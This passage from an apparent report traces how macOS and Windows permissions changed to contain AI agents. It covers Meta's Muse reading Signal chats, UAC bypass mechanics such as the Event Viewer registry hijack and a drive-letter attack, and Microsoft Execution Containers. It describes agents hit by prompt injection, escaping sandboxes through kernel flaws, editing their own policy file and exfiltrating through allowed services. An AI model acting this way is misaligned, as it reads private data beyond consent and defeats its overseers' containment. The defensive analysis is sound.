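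A second set of reports showed that messages could leak without Full Disk Access. In November, Reuters described internal posts by Meta employees about Muse. One employee had received a reminder on her phone to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service (Ma, *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*, 2026). According to Uniting Now (*META’S NEW AI ASSISTANT UNEXPECTEDLY ACCESSED PRIVATE SIGNAL CHATS*, 2026), Reuters worked with Signal staff to confirm that Muse could read Signal chats on Macs and Android phones. On a Mac, Muse used accessibility tools and screenshots, so it didn't have to break Signal's encryption or open its files. iPhones blocked Muse from reading the chats. Meta called the cases isolated incidents (Constantin, *‘An extreme privacy violation’*, 2026).

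### Apple's notice, and macOS 27.3

On 2 October 2026, days after Aten's first article, Apple published a notice to developers about Full Disk Access. Apple named no company, but said that some developers were using the setting in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding. A messaging app's data could also expose the people at the other end of the conversation. Apple promised new controls that would require "very explicit user action", and warned that the risk would grow as AI agents became more capable.

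The notice gave no details, which worried people whose software depended on the setting. Dave Nanian, who makes the backup program SuperDuper, called it "ominous". Ben Lovejoy of 9to5Mac hoped Apple wouldn't repeat what it did with screen recording in macOS 15, when it made users confirm the permission every week and after each restart.

Apple showed developers the new controls on 16 November, in the second beta of macOS 27.3. They had not reached the public by 7 December, when Apple gave developers a release candidate, the version it will ship if nobody finds further bugs (MacRumors, *macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Release Candidate Now Available for Developers*, 2026). *Apple Releases macOS 27.3 Golden Gate Release Candidate* (Levytam, 2026) lists the more detailed privacy controls among the release candidate's features.

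The biggest change to Full Disk Access is that users can now share some protected folders with an app, instead of all or none. When they add an app, the default button is "Choose Folders", which limits the app to the folders they pick. For example, a user could let a spam filter read the mail folder but not their text messages.

Giving a program Full Disk Access now takes much longer. ESET's instructions for its antivirus program on earlier versions have three steps: open Privacy & Security in System Settings, open the Full Disk Access list, and turn on the switch beside the program. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes the new procedure.

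| Stage | Before macOS 27.3 | macOS 27.3 test version |
|---|---|---|
| Find the app | Usually already in the list | Click +, then locate the app on the disk |
| Decide how much to share | No choice | Click "Bypass System Protections" instead of "Choose Folders" |
| Confirm | Turn on the switch | Click a red OK button for each kind of data, then "Turn On Full Disk Access" |

After the user opened the list, granting an app access used to take one click. It now takes four actions plus one for each kind of data, so five kinds would take nine actions. These counts exclude the password that macOS requires. Apple also removed the option to drag the app's icon into the list, a shortcut that many developers had recommended.

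Apple split "Device Control and Data Access" in two. One half is called Accessibility again and meant for assistive technology, such as screen readers. The other, "System & App Protection Override", is for programs that automate or control other apps, so AI agents will generally need it. Users can choose which apps such a program may control, for example Mail but not Messages.

They can also let the program control everything. In that case, Apple asks them to confirm five separate powers:

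- Read, change, delete and export all their data.
- View hidden and recently deleted photos.
- Browse websites as the user.
- Control the Mac, its apps and its settings.
- Monitor everything the user does.

Users can make a program ask every time it needs access. A blue indicator in the menu bar shows when one app is controlling another through the new setting. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* that early testers complained they couldn't dismiss it, even for window-management tools they had already approved. Within a day, 9to5Mac had published a Terminal command that hides the indicator.

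Disk backup programs and assistive technology can avoid most of this. Their developers can ask Apple for an entitlement that preserves the old procedure for new installations, and for now, apps that Apple already knows keep the old behaviour without one. This spares blind users a long series of warnings before they can use a screen reader. It also lets Apple decide what counts as a backup program.

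Permissions that users granted before 27.3 remain in force, so the update should not interrupt backups. But anyone who gave Muse Full Disk Access in September will still be sharing their messages with it. The Files & Folders settings now show a red stop sign beside any app with full access, but users have to open the settings to see it.

### What developers still can't ask for

Apple told developers to make sure their apps could work with access to only some folders. But an app still has no way to tell macOS which folders it needs, or to find out which ones the user has chosen. The developer has to list the folders in the app or in a manual, and the user has to find them in System Settings. Apple's support page advises people who don't know what to choose to contact the developer.

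This makes the safer option harder to use than it should be. A developer whose app needs two folders may get support requests from customers who picked only one, and could avoid them by telling everyone to grant full access. Kevin Grant, another developer Tsai quoted, doubted that any app would handle every combination of answers, and wanted apps to be able to request the combination they needed. Android developers also had to handle refusals after 2015, but their apps could check which permissions they had.

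Tsai also wanted a read-only option. An agent that searches old mail for receipts doesn't need to change or delete it. With read-only access, a mistake or a prompt injection couldn't destroy the files, although the agent could still send copies elsewhere if it had internet access.

Apple's wording was another difficulty. In *System & App Protection Override* (2026), Tsai struggled to match Apple's announcement to what he found in the settings. The word "control" seemed to mean different things on different pages, and the description of Accessibility still said that apps could control other apps as if they were the user. If this confused an experienced Mac developer, it will confuse many of the people Apple wants to protect. Apple may still be able to fix this, since Microsoft made its UAC dialogs much easier to understand by rewriting them for Windows 7.

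People who run agents unattended objected to the number of warnings. Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, had wanted fewer prompts so that agents could work unsupervised, and complained that Apple had added frightening new ones. Even on a Mac with no personal data, he couldn't leave an agent alone to build iPhone apps. Another developer, Kyle Howells, recalled Apple's commercial mocking Vista's prompts and thought macOS was now worse.

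Howells's comparison is only partly fair, because most of Apple's new confirmations appear once, when the user sets up an app. They are unlikely to cause habituation unless people install such apps often or choose to be asked every time. Steinberger's complaint is stronger, because a setting designed to protect personal data does little good on a computer that has none.

### Siri's advantage

Siri, Apple's own assistant, can reach much of the same data without going through any of these dialogs. Federico Viticci noted in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci, 2026) that Siri doesn't appear in the Full Disk Access list. Heer pointed out that in macOS 27 users have to exclude an app if they don't want Siri to use its data. A competing agent can't reach this data until the user grants it access, which now requires clicking past a series of red buttons.

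Heer didn't think Apple's motive was to protect Siri, but he worried that platform owners could use security as an argument for limiting competition. There are reasons to treat Siri differently. Apple already controls the operating system, so keeping Siri out of a folder wouldn't stop Apple from reading it, and users have accepted Apple's terms. But Siri, like other agents, reads messages from strangers and isn't immune to prompt injection. Apple could answer much of the criticism by letting people choose which folders and apps Siri can access, in the same settings as other agents.

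Several early critics nevertheless liked the result. Gruber had feared in October that Apple would make his own tools unusable. After seeing the November version, he wrote that the changes gave users more control and called them "a very considered design". Viticci sympathized with the complaint about Siri but concluded that the new system was better for more people. Experts could still click through the warnings and give Claude or Codex the whole disk, while others could limit an agent to a few folders. He thought the option to set limits might encourage cautious people to try agents from Meta or OpenAI, provided those companies supported the new settings.

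Nanian was relieved too, because SuperDuper still worked. But the developer Ron Elemans found that a macOS function for coordinating access to files no longer worked with certain databases, and he couldn't tell whether Apple had intended this.

Viticci's verdict applies best to people installing an agent for the first time. Someone in Aten's position would have to either confirm explicitly that Muse could read their messages or leave that folder out. An agent allowed to control only Mail should no longer be able to read Signal through Accessibility. However, people often install an agent because they want it to search their mail and messages. They will have to share those folders, which leaves the contents exposed to prompt injection.

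## 2024 to 2026: Windows replaces User Account Control

Apple's recent changes to the Mac limit which data a program can read. Microsoft plans similar limits for Windows, but it began with an older problem, how programs gain administrator rights. Since 2024 it has been developing Administrator Protection to replace User Account Control (UAC). The replacement is still far from complete, because Administrator Protection is off by default.

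### A hidden administrator account

Under UAC, an administrator's elevated and ordinary programs ran in the same account, so they shared user folders and the user's personal part of the registry. *Evolving the Windows User Model* (spoofy, 2025), a post by a member of a Microsoft security team, attributes many of the classic ways to bypass UAC to this sharing.

One of them used Event Viewer, a Windows program for reading system logs. When Event Viewer starts, it looks in the registry for the location of another program it has to run. It checks the user's part of the registry first, where there is normally no entry, and then the part that all users share. Malware with ordinary rights could add the missing entry and point it to its own program. Because Windows let Event Viewer elevate automatically, the attacker's program then ran with administrator rights without prompting the user.

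Administrator Protection runs elevated programs under a different account. Suppose Anna is an administrator on her PC. She signs in with reduced rights. If she starts an installer that needs more, Windows asks her to approve it through Windows Hello, using her face, fingerprint or a PIN. Windows then runs the installer under a hidden account called admin_Anna, which it creates the first time she needs it. According to Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026), when the installer closes, Windows destroys the token that gave it administrator rights, so Anna's next administrative task requires a new approval.

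The hidden account has no password, so Windows blocks other programs from logging on to it by accepting logons only from a short list of system processes. Chester (2025), in *Administrator Protection Review*, found only one program on that list, the one that handles the elevation prompt.

Since admin_Anna has its own folders and its own part of the registry, a false entry in Anna's registry no longer affects Event Viewer when it runs with administrator rights. Microsoft also removed nearly all automatic elevation. Microsoft tested the new design against 79 known ways around UAC, and spoofy reported that the design fully or partly blocked 78 of them. The post doesn't include the number that were only partly blocked.

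A standard user who elevates a program with an administrator's password already gets the same separation of files and settings, but somebody has to know that password. James Forshaw of Google Project Zero regards Administrator Protection as a third form of UAC because it uses UAC's infrastructure and much of its code.

### What the separation breaks

Suppose Anna starts her old bookkeeping program with administrator rights. It now runs as a hidden account, admin_Anna, so when it opens "Documents" it gets that account's folder, and her bookkeeping files aren't there. Her font and colour settings are missing too. If she saves a new file in that folder, she won't find it the next time she starts the program normally.

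Microsoft's *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) warns developers about these effects and advises them to run their programs with ordinary rights, elevating only for tasks that need it. Programs written this way also work properly in a standard account, as Microsoft had wanted since Vista.

Microsoft's own development tool, Visual Studio, isn't ready for Administrator Protection. It normally stores extensions separately for each user, so the ones Anna installed disappear when she runs it as an administrator. Microsoft says most of the incompatibilities are minor but some could block certain work, and it doesn't support running Visual Studio with administrator rights while Administrator Protection is on.

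### Nine bypasses

Microsoft asked Forshaw, who had found several complicated ways around UAC, to look for weaknesses before the release. He found nine ways for a program with ordinary rights to gain administrator rights without a prompt. Some were UAC bypasses that researchers had already published, and others came from mistakes in the new code.

The attack that Forshaw described in detail depended on how Windows handles drive letters. Windows creates a logon session when someone signs in, and each session can have its own directory of drive letters. When a program opens a file on the C: drive, Windows checks the session's directory first and then the system-wide one. An attacker who can write to the drive-letter directory for an elevated program's session can redirect "C:" to a folder of their choice, and the program will load the attacker's code from there.

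Windows doesn't create a session's directory until a program needs it. Forshaw had known for years that an ordinary program could trigger this step for an administrator's session and gain control of the directory. He had never found a practical use for this, because under UAC all of a user's elevated programs shared one session, whose directory already existed by the time malware could run. Administrator Protection creates a new session for every elevation, so each time there is a brief period in which malware could create the directory first.

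The attack combined five separate Windows behaviours, including a protection Microsoft had added to stop other attacks on the C: drive, so it's understandable that Microsoft's testers missed the combination. Forshaw hadn't reported the original weakness because UAC wasn't a security boundary and there was "no point reporting it". Microsoft's decision not to fix ways around UAC therefore kept it from learning about a flaw that mattered later.

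Microsoft fixed all nine bypasses, some before the first public release and the others in later security updates. Forshaw praised the quick response but thought the design should have been bolder, because adapting UAC had carried over almost twenty years of unfixed bypasses. He would have preferred a system that could give a user one extra right for a particular task. An installer running as admin_Anna still has an administrator's full power, even if it only needs to add files to one folder.

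Chester, of the security company SpecterOps, had been less impressed with a test version in June 2025, calling the feature "just a thin wrapper around a separate account". Two published UAC bypasses still worked, because the part of Windows that handles network logons could issue the old kind of full-rights token for the user's own account. Microsoft had acknowledged this problem in January and was working on fixes. Chester's criticism of the unfinished product is fair, but it doesn't show how well the released version resists attacks.

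Researchers have continued to find flaws. Brink's *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11* reproduces the description of CVE-2025-60718, which may be one of the nine flaws Forshaw found. It involved accessibility tools, such as the on-screen keyboard, which Windows allows to control the windows of more privileged programs. Malware could take over such a tool and use it to reach an elevated program. Mondoo's *Windows Administrator Protection Secure Feature Bypass Vulnerability* describes another flaw, rated 7.8 out of 10 for severity, that let someone who already had access to the computer bypass the protection.

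### Microsoft withdraws the word "boundary"

At first, Microsoft promised to treat Administrator Protection as a security boundary. In earlier documentation, which Brink copied, it promised "our support to fix any reported security bugs" and contrasted this with UAC. The promise was reasonable because the new design removed the main reasons for not making it about UAC. If elevated programs share no files or settings with ordinary ones and every elevation needs approval, a silent route to administrator rights is a bug that Microsoft can fix without taking away something users rely on.

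Microsoft has since changed its position. Its notes for the update that brought the feature back, *August 27, 2026—KB5120998* (2026), state that the feature is "not classified as a formal security boundary". Documentation revised the same day omits the earlier promise. The notes don't explain the change.

This may matter less for repairs than it seems to, because under its servicing criteria Microsoft also promises fixes for certain security features that aren't boundaries, as long as they have no known limits built into their design. UAC isn't one of those features, and the August notes don't specify whether Administrator Protection is, so a researcher who finds a tenth bypass can't be sure what Microsoft will do about it. Microsoft has a good record so far, but it built that record while still calling the feature a boundary.

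### Release, withdrawal and return

Testers could try an early version by October 2024. In May 2025, Microsoft said it wanted to turn the feature on by default "very soon".

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Microsoft released the feature in an optional Windows 11 update, off by default |
| 17 November 2025 | Microsoft changed the update's notes to say the feature would arrive later |
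| By 1 December 2025 | Microsoft had disabled it |
| March 2026 | It returned to test versions, still off by default |
| 27 August 2026 | Microsoft began releasing it again, in another optional update |
| September 2026 | Microsoft planned to include it in the monthly security update |

The log in Microsoft's *October 28, 2025—KB5067036* (2025) lists the November change. *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7965* (2026) announced the return in March, and *What is new in Windows 11 for August 2026* (2026) gives the plan for September.

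Microsoft hasn't said exactly what broke. Forshaw wrote that the withdrawal was due to an application compatibility issue and was probably unrelated to his findings. In January 2026 Microsoft called the problem "a reliability issue" and named no program.

Users on the forum where Brink posted described a problem that might explain why Microsoft withdrew the feature. One had used an unofficial tool to force it on after Microsoft disabled it, and found that a Surface laptop no longer woke properly from sleep, showing a black screen or getting stuck at the lock screen. Another user had similar trouble. The first user later reported that a newer test version had fixed the problem. Failing to wake properly would count as unreliable behavior, but reports from two people running a disabled feature can't establish why Microsoft withdrew it.

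Administrator Protection now works on the Home, Pro, Enterprise and Education editions of Windows 11, but Microsoft doesn't yet support it on Windows Server or on Windows PCs that run in its cloud. Organisations can turn it on for managed devices. Windows Report's *KB5079492 (Dev) & KB5079491 (Beta) Bring Administrator Protection Toggle* reported that testers had also received a switch in Settings.

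Administrator Protection is off by default, so most PCs presumably still use UAC with automatic elevation. Forshaw thought the feature would improve security "assuming it becomes enabled by default", but he still advised people never to work as administrators.

### Signed programs and phone-style prompts

Administrator Protection leaves ambient authority in place, so a malicious program could still read Anna's tax return. In February 2026, Microsoft announced two further changes that would address more of what ordinary programs do.

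In its announcement, *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026), Microsoft says apps are increasingly overriding users' settings or installing other software without their knowledge. Under Baseline Security Mode, Windows would by default run only properly signed apps, services and drivers. Users and administrators could make exceptions for particular apps, and developers could check whether the protection was on and whether anyone had made an exception.

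User Transparency and Consent would add prompts like those on a phone. Windows would ask before an app used the camera, the microphone or the user's files, or installed software the user hadn't intended to install. People could review their answers later and withdraw permission. The same approach would cover AI agents.

Anna's bookkeeping program dates from 2002 and has no signature, so Baseline Security Mode would block it until she made an exception. She could do that without switching off the protection for everything else, which S mode didn't allow. But only the consent prompts would stop a signed program from opening the tax return.

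In its announcement, Microsoft didn't say whether permission would cover one file, a folder or all of a user's documents. It also didn't say whether picking a file in the normal "Open" dialog would count as permission, as it does on a Mac. These details will determine how well the prompts work.

Microsoft says it will introduce the changes in phases, beginning by showing users and administrators what apps and agents are doing. It will also give developers tools to adapt, and "well-behaved" apps will keep working in the meantime. The first phase resembles a log-only mode, but Microsoft did not set a date for enforcement or define "well-behaved".

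The six software companies quoted in the announcement all supported the plans. Jacob DePriest of 1Password stressed the need to protect sensitive data "without adding friction". Ari Weinstein of OpenAI said people would need more visibility and control as agents became more capable. Raycast was in favour even though its users might see more prompts than most, because its productivity tool works closely with other parts of Windows. These statements are weak evidence of how the wider software industry will react, because Microsoft chose them and most developers had nothing to test at the time.

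### What has shipped

In November 2026 Microsoft released a preview of the narrower Windows baseline protection. Microsoft's *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* (2026) describes it as the result of the first phase of work, with general release planned for 2027. Noureen's *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT* (2026) also reports the preview.

Baseline protection checks eight existing safeguards when the computer starts. They include Secure Boot, rules for signed drivers, and memory integrity, which lets only trusted code run in the kernel. If all eight are on, Windows reports that the device meets the baseline. If not, it lists the missing safeguards, and owners of personal PCs can press one button to turn them on and restart. Apps can also request the result or cryptographic proof of it.

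None of the eight requirements stops an ordinary unsigned program from running. The preview therefore covers the part of the February plan about drivers and startup, which is also the part least likely to break old software. The phone-style prompts for ordinary apps don't appear to have reached users yet.

Microsoft has gone further with memory integrity. Its *Expanding memory integrity protection across Windows devices* says Windows will turn it on automatically on eligible PCs, starting gradually in October 2026. Windows first checks the hardware, compatibility and likely effect on speed, and it leaves the protection off where a user or administrator has explicitly disabled it. Anna would see no prompt, and the check should find any incompatible driver on her PC before the driver stopped working.

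### Lessons taken from Vista, and those left

Administrator Protection corrects the two decisions that weakened UAC most, the shared account and automatic elevation. A small exception remains for certain programs that run at sign-in, and only an administrator can add programs to that list.

Removing automatic elevation brings back some of the prompts that made Vista unpopular. Chester warned readers to expect more of them. spoofy conceded this but expected "many fewer than the Vista days", because Microsoft had since removed many unnecessary elevations. That is plausible, but the post included no prompt counts. Microsoft could measure the new design against the limit of two prompts a session that DeVaan's trial suggested. It should count the consent prompts too, since users won't care which part of Windows a prompt comes from.

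Windows Hello makes it harder for malware to approve its own request, but it doesn't help Anna judge the request. Her fingerprint proves that she was at the computer, but she may give it as automatically as she once clicked Continue. Forshaw noted that users may not be able to tell what is about to happen from the program named in the prompt. An approved program can also load a malicious component from an unsafe folder without the user knowing.

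Microsoft is being more careful with old software than it was in 2007. Vista put UAC on every new installation at once, whereas the February plans allow for exceptions and a period of observation. But a feature that is off by default puts little pressure on developers to update their software. Microsoft has also set no deadline for Administrator Protection or the consent prompts, whereas Google eventually set one for Android permissions.

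Microsoft also hasn't said whether its own apps will have to ask for permission to read Anna's files. If its Copilot assistant could read her documents without asking, while a competitor's assistant had to ask, Microsoft would be exempting its own software again, as it did in Windows 7.

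## 2024 to 2026: Windows and phones open to AI agents

While Microsoft was rebuilding the way programs gain administrator rights, it was adding AI features with access to much more of what users do. One of them, Recall, caused trouble before it went on sale. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 for a new class of PCs with chips designed to run AI models. Recall saves an image of the screen every few seconds, extracts the text and lets users search for anything they have looked at, such as a recipe on a website whose name they have forgotten. It isn't an AI agent, because it doesn't act on anyone's behalf.

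### Recall

Microsoft planned to switch Recall on by default. The images stayed on the PC, and disk encryption protected them if the PC was stolen. But Windows unlocks the disk when it starts, so this encryption doesn't stop one of the user's programs from reading what another has saved. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher and former Microsoft employee, found that Recall kept the text from these images in an unencrypted database in the user's profile folder. The database could include passwords or bank balances that had appeared on the screen.

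Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a tool called TotalRecall that copied the data and searched it. Windows restricted access to the folder, but James Forshaw, who later tested Administrator Protection, showed that a program could open it without administrator rights. The user's account owned the files, so any program running under that account could change who was allowed to read them. Malware running under a user's account had always been able to steal the user's documents. Recall would have added a searchable record of months of activity, including messages the user had since deleted.

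On 7 June 2024 Microsoft said that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. Six days later it postponed the launch planned for 18 June. In September it described a new design, in which Recall encrypts its data and handles it inside an enclave, an area of memory that even administrators and the kernel can't read. A filter is meant to leave out passwords and card numbers. Users have to unlock Recall with Windows Hello, and they can also remove it. Microsoft released Recall to testers in November 2024 and to the public in April 2025, ten months late.

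The new design removed the easiest attack, but the images still have to leave the enclave to appear on the screen. In 2026 Hagenah showed that once the user had unlocked Recall, malware in the same account could plant code in the program that displays the images and take whatever that program received. Microsoft replied that this didn't cross a security boundary. Russinovich had said much the same about User Account Control in 2007, also because Microsoft doesn't promise that Windows will protect a user's programs from one another.

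Some developers acted on their own to keep Recall from capturing their apps. In May 2025 the messaging service Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default, using a setting meant to stop people copying films. Signal said Microsoft had given it no better option. Recall already skipped private browsing windows, but other apps had no comparable way to mark their contents as private. The block could interfere with screen readers, so Signal let users turn it off. In July the Brave browser began reporting every tab to Windows as private so that Recall would skip it.

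These blocks protect even people who have never heard of Recall, such as those whose messages appear on somebody else's PC. They also suggest that the developers didn't trust Microsoft's filter to do this. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published how many people turned Recall on, so it is unclear whether the redesign persuaded people to use it.

### The "agentic OS"

On 10 November 2025 Pavan Davuluri, who runs Microsoft's Windows division, wrote on X that Windows was "evolving into an agentic OS". The replies were overwhelmingly hostile. Many people wanted Microsoft to fix bugs and stop adding AI features they hadn't asked for, rather than objecting to the security of agents. Davuluri closed the replies and a few days later conceded that the company had work to do, for instance on inconsistent dialogs and the experience of power users.

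Microsoft took the angry replies on X seriously, although they are a poor sample of a billion Windows users. In March 2026 it promised to remove some of the Copilot buttons it had put into programs such as Notepad and Photos. By October Davuluri was using a new slogan, "the OS for hybrid intelligence", according to Millward's *Microsoft Touts ‘Hybrid Intelligence,’ Agent Security Push And New AI PCs* (2026). The plan seems to have changed less than the slogan, since Davuluri also promised "the most secure platform for agents" in the same speech.

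### A separate account and desktop

A week after Davuluri's post, Microsoft began giving testers agent workspace, a separate area of Windows in which an agent can work while the user does something else. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the setting that enables it is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, but it then applies to everyone who uses the PC.

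Suppose Anna, from the earlier example, asks Microsoft's experimental agent, Copilot Actions, to sort a year of receipts. Windows runs the agent under its own account, in a separate session with its own desktop. The agent clicks and types on that desktop and has only a limited view of what Anna is doing on hers. Because the agent has its own account, Windows can apply its oldest protection, the access list on each file, to the agent. Microsoft chose this design over a full virtual machine because it uses less memory and processor time.

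By default, the agent's account can still use any app installed for all users, and it can open any folder that every account on the PC can open. Anna can keep the agent away from an app by installing the app only for particular users, but few people install software that way.

Agents can also use connectors instead of clicking through an app's windows. A connector is a small server that offers an app's functions or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Developers list their connectors in a registry on the PC. By default, Windows also runs connectors inside the workspace, and it asks for the user's permission before an agent uses them.

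Microsoft's plans for logs are less advanced. One of its design goals is that agents must be able to record what they do and that Windows "should be able to verify" this with a log that reveals tampering, but the 2025 article doesn't describe a log that Anna could open. The separate account does at least let Windows distinguish the agent's actions from hers.

Another principle is that nobody except an agent's owner, not even an administrator, should have special access to the agent. This will be hard to achieve on Windows, where administrators can switch off protections.

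The separate account caused problems in some older parts of Windows. A user who tried to shut down the PC during a Copilot Actions conversation could get a warning that someone else was still using it and might lose unsaved work. On some company PCs, management software created profiles for the agents' accounts and didn't delete them. These faults are small, but like the bigger ones under User Account Control, they occur because a lot of software is written on the assumption that a second account belongs to a second person.

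Microsoft warned that a prompt injection could still lead an agent in the workspace to steal data or install malware. The separate desktop only limits what the agent can reach after a successful injection, so the possible damage depends largely on which folders the user has shared.

### Six folders and one answer

In the first test version, the setting applied to all agents. When it was on, Windows gave any agent that needed files from the user's profile read and write access to Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Users could withdraw that access only by turning the whole feature off.

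Microsoft changed this default. In preview builds 26100.7344 and later, Windows asks the user the first time an agent requests access to these folders, and each agent has its own settings page with three choices: "Allow always", "Ask every time" and "Never allow". Microsoft gives no date for the change, but it had probably arrived by the latest dated revision of its article, on 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after the workspace began to reach testers.

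Consent now applies to each agent separately, but one answer still covers all six folders. If Anna lets the agent into Documents for her receipts, it can also read and change her tax return and her photos. She could move the receipts to a folder that every account can open and refuse the agent access to the six folders. It would be easier if Windows let her pick one folder, as macOS 27.3 does.

Microsoft also set a goal of having users approve "all queries for user data as well as actions taken". An agent that sorts 400 receipts might make thousands of these queries. Prompts at that rate would be worse than anything in Vista, so it is sensible to relax the goal by offering "Allow always". Cautious users can choose "Ask every time", but they may well get used to clicking yes. User Transparency and Consent, the phone-style prompts that Microsoft announced in February 2026, should eventually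 put agents and ordinary apps under similar rules.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

Agent workspace leaves the main decision to the user. In June 2026 Microsoft previewed Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which lets the developer set the limits beforehand. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes MXC as a layer between an agent and the operating system's sandboxes. The developer writes one policy, and MXC translates it into the rules of whichever sandbox the program uses. MXC is open source and also works on macOS and Linux.

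A policy lists the folders the code may read and those it may also change. It specifies which network destinations the code may contact, and whether it may use the clipboard or show anything on the screen. The developer can put a whole agent in the container, or only the code the model writes and the tools it calls.

Microsoft offers or plans several kinds of container, because a stronger one usually takes longer to start and uses more memory.

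| Container | How it separates the agent | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Runs code in the user's own session, with limits on files and network | Released |
| Session isolation | Gives the agent its own account, clipboard and input devices | Offered on Windows |
| Linux container | Runs Linux tools behind limits that Windows enforces | Offered on Windows |
| Micro-VM | Runs code in a small virtual machine with its own kernel | Experimental |

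Process isolation suits a coding agent that runs hundreds of short commands, since a programmer won't wait long for each one. But code in a process container shares the Windows kernel with everything else on the PC, so it may be able to escape by exploiting a kernel flaw. Microsoft wants micro-VMs for this reason, and cites research showing that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. Code in a micro-VM would also have to get past the hypervisor, the layer beneath the operating system, to reach the user's files.

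Session isolation resembles agent workspace. Because the agent has its own clipboard and input, it can't easily send fake clicks to the user's programs or read what the user has copied. In June Microsoft said the first version would support only sessions without an interactive desktop, so agents that have to click through a program's windows would need a later version.

### The website and the server configuration

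Microsoft announced general availability on 7 October 2026. Its announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to use the programmer's tools and edit the repository that holds the website's source code. It may also need to read the live server's configuration to understand how the site runs, but it shouldn't change that configuration.

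The developer's policy would let the agent read and write the repository, and read the configuration and tools. Suppose it also blocks all network connections. The agent edits a page and runs a test, which fails because of a server setting. The model selects changing the setting as the quickest fix. That may be reasonable, but it could take the live site down.

| What the agent tries | What the policy says | Result |
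|---|---|---|
| Edit a page in the repository | Read and write | Works |
| Read the server configuration | Read only | Works |
| Change the server configuration | Read only | Fails |
| Open the user's tax return | Not listed | Fails |
| Send a file to an outside address | Network blocked | Fails |

The third attempt fails regardless of what led the model to make it, even if a hostile comment in the source code had suggested the change. The surrounding software returns the error to the model, which can try another solution or report what it needs. "An agent cannot be its own security authority," Microsoft writes, and the policy stays outside the agent's control. The developer has to keep the policy file out of the repository, though, because the agent could otherwise edit the file and have wider access the next time it runs.

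The container also doesn't prevent the agent from misusing the access it has. The agent can write anything in the repository, including the script that installs the site on the server. If a programmer later runs that script outside the container without reading it, the script can still change the configuration. The agent can also read any password in the configuration. It can't send the password anywhere while the network is blocked, but many coding agents need to download software packages, and the agent might send the password through any address the developer allows.

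Remote services are a bigger gap. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) points out that a container can stop a program from reaching a file or an address, but can't control what an account may do on a service such as GitHub. If the live server had a web interface and the agent held a password for it, the agent could change the configuration there despite the read-only rule on the local file. Similarly, a container could keep the mail agent from the first example away from the tax documents on the PC, but an agent that can reach the mail server to read messages may also be able to send them.

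### How a developer finds the right policy

If a developer writes too strict a policy, the agent keeps failing. To help with this, MXC includes an audit mode that records everything the code tries to open, and the developer can turn the record into a policy, according to Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026). The sandbox is off in this log-only mode, so developers should use it only with code they trust.

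Audit mode has the same weaknesses as SELinux's log-only trials. The log can omit things the agent will need later and can include actions caused by a prompt injection. This is manageable for the website agent, because the programmer knows which folders belong to the project. It is harder to manage for an assistant that must handle any request.

### What shipped, and what Microsoft still promises

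Microsoft warned in the notes to the preview's code that some of its policies allowed too much and that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". On Windows, developers couldn't yet block an agent from a folder inside one it was allowed to use, or limit it to particular network addresses.

By October, Spcnet.it listed both kinds of rule among MXC's features, but support still varied between containers. CodeReport Global advised developers to test the exact combination of system and container they planned to use. Process containers need Windows 11 version 24H2 or later.

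General availability means that Microsoft considers the tool ready for use, but it is weak evidence of how well the tool resists attack. Some of its parts offer more assurance, because Microsoft already lists AppContainer, separate user accounts and virtual machines as security boundaries. Microsoft's guide to process containers covers AppContainer, and session isolation relies on separate user accounts. Rules that predate MXC may therefore require Microsoft to fix a flaw that lets an agent escape one of these boundaries. Microsoft wouldn't have to fix a policy that gave an agent access to the whole Documents folder, because that would be the developer's mistake.

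Two days after the release, Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, listed the agents and tools that supported MXC, including OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenClaw, Replit, LM Studio and Nvidia's OpenShell. Anthropic's Claude Code, Perplexity, Manus, Box and Raycast were due to follow. The list is impressive for a new tool and includes competitors of Microsoft. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on stage with his Microsoft counterpart that agents would be a "nonstarter" without MXC, but Nvidia was also selling the chips for some of the PCs on show.

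The list doesn't show how many people use these agents inside a container, because a product can support MXC but leave it off, or run only part of its work in a container. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes an arrangement in which the agent runs in the user's session and its tool calls "can" run in containers. Microsoft hasn't published how many agents run this way by default, or how often users and developers loosen the policy.

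Some of what Microsoft described in June was still missing in October.

| Feature | What Microsoft said in June 2026 | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that a company sets for its PCs through Intune, Microsoft's management service | Teams "can use" them to require containers | Due "soon" |
| Agent identities from Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service | Windows attributes the agent's actions to its own identity | Due "soon" |
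| Monitoring of local agents with Agent 365 | "Now" part of the product | Controls for containers due "soon" |
| Micro-VMs | Planned | Experimental |

The first of these matters most, because Windows doesn't otherwise force an agent into an MXC container. A developer can skip MXC and ship an agent that runs with all the user's rights, just as most Mac developers outside Apple's store still ship programs without a sandbox. A company could use Intune rules to require containers on its managed devices. When Noureen reported on the Ignite conference in November, Microsoft was presenting MXC as a way for organisations to govern their agents. Someone who installs an agent on a home PC has no administrator to require a container.

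MXC has an advantage over the Mac sandbox of 2012 because agents are new, so their developers have fewer old features to lose. A company that sells a coding agent also has good reason to tell customers that the agent can't wreck their servers. Converting a program takes less work too, since a developer can put a single tool in a container and leave the rest of the program alone.

### Declared actions on phones

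Phones start from a better position because every app already runs in a sandbox. But the sandbox also limits an agent, which can do very little on a phone unless the other apps cooperate. Apple and Google have both built a way for apps to cooperate by declaring actions for an agent to use.

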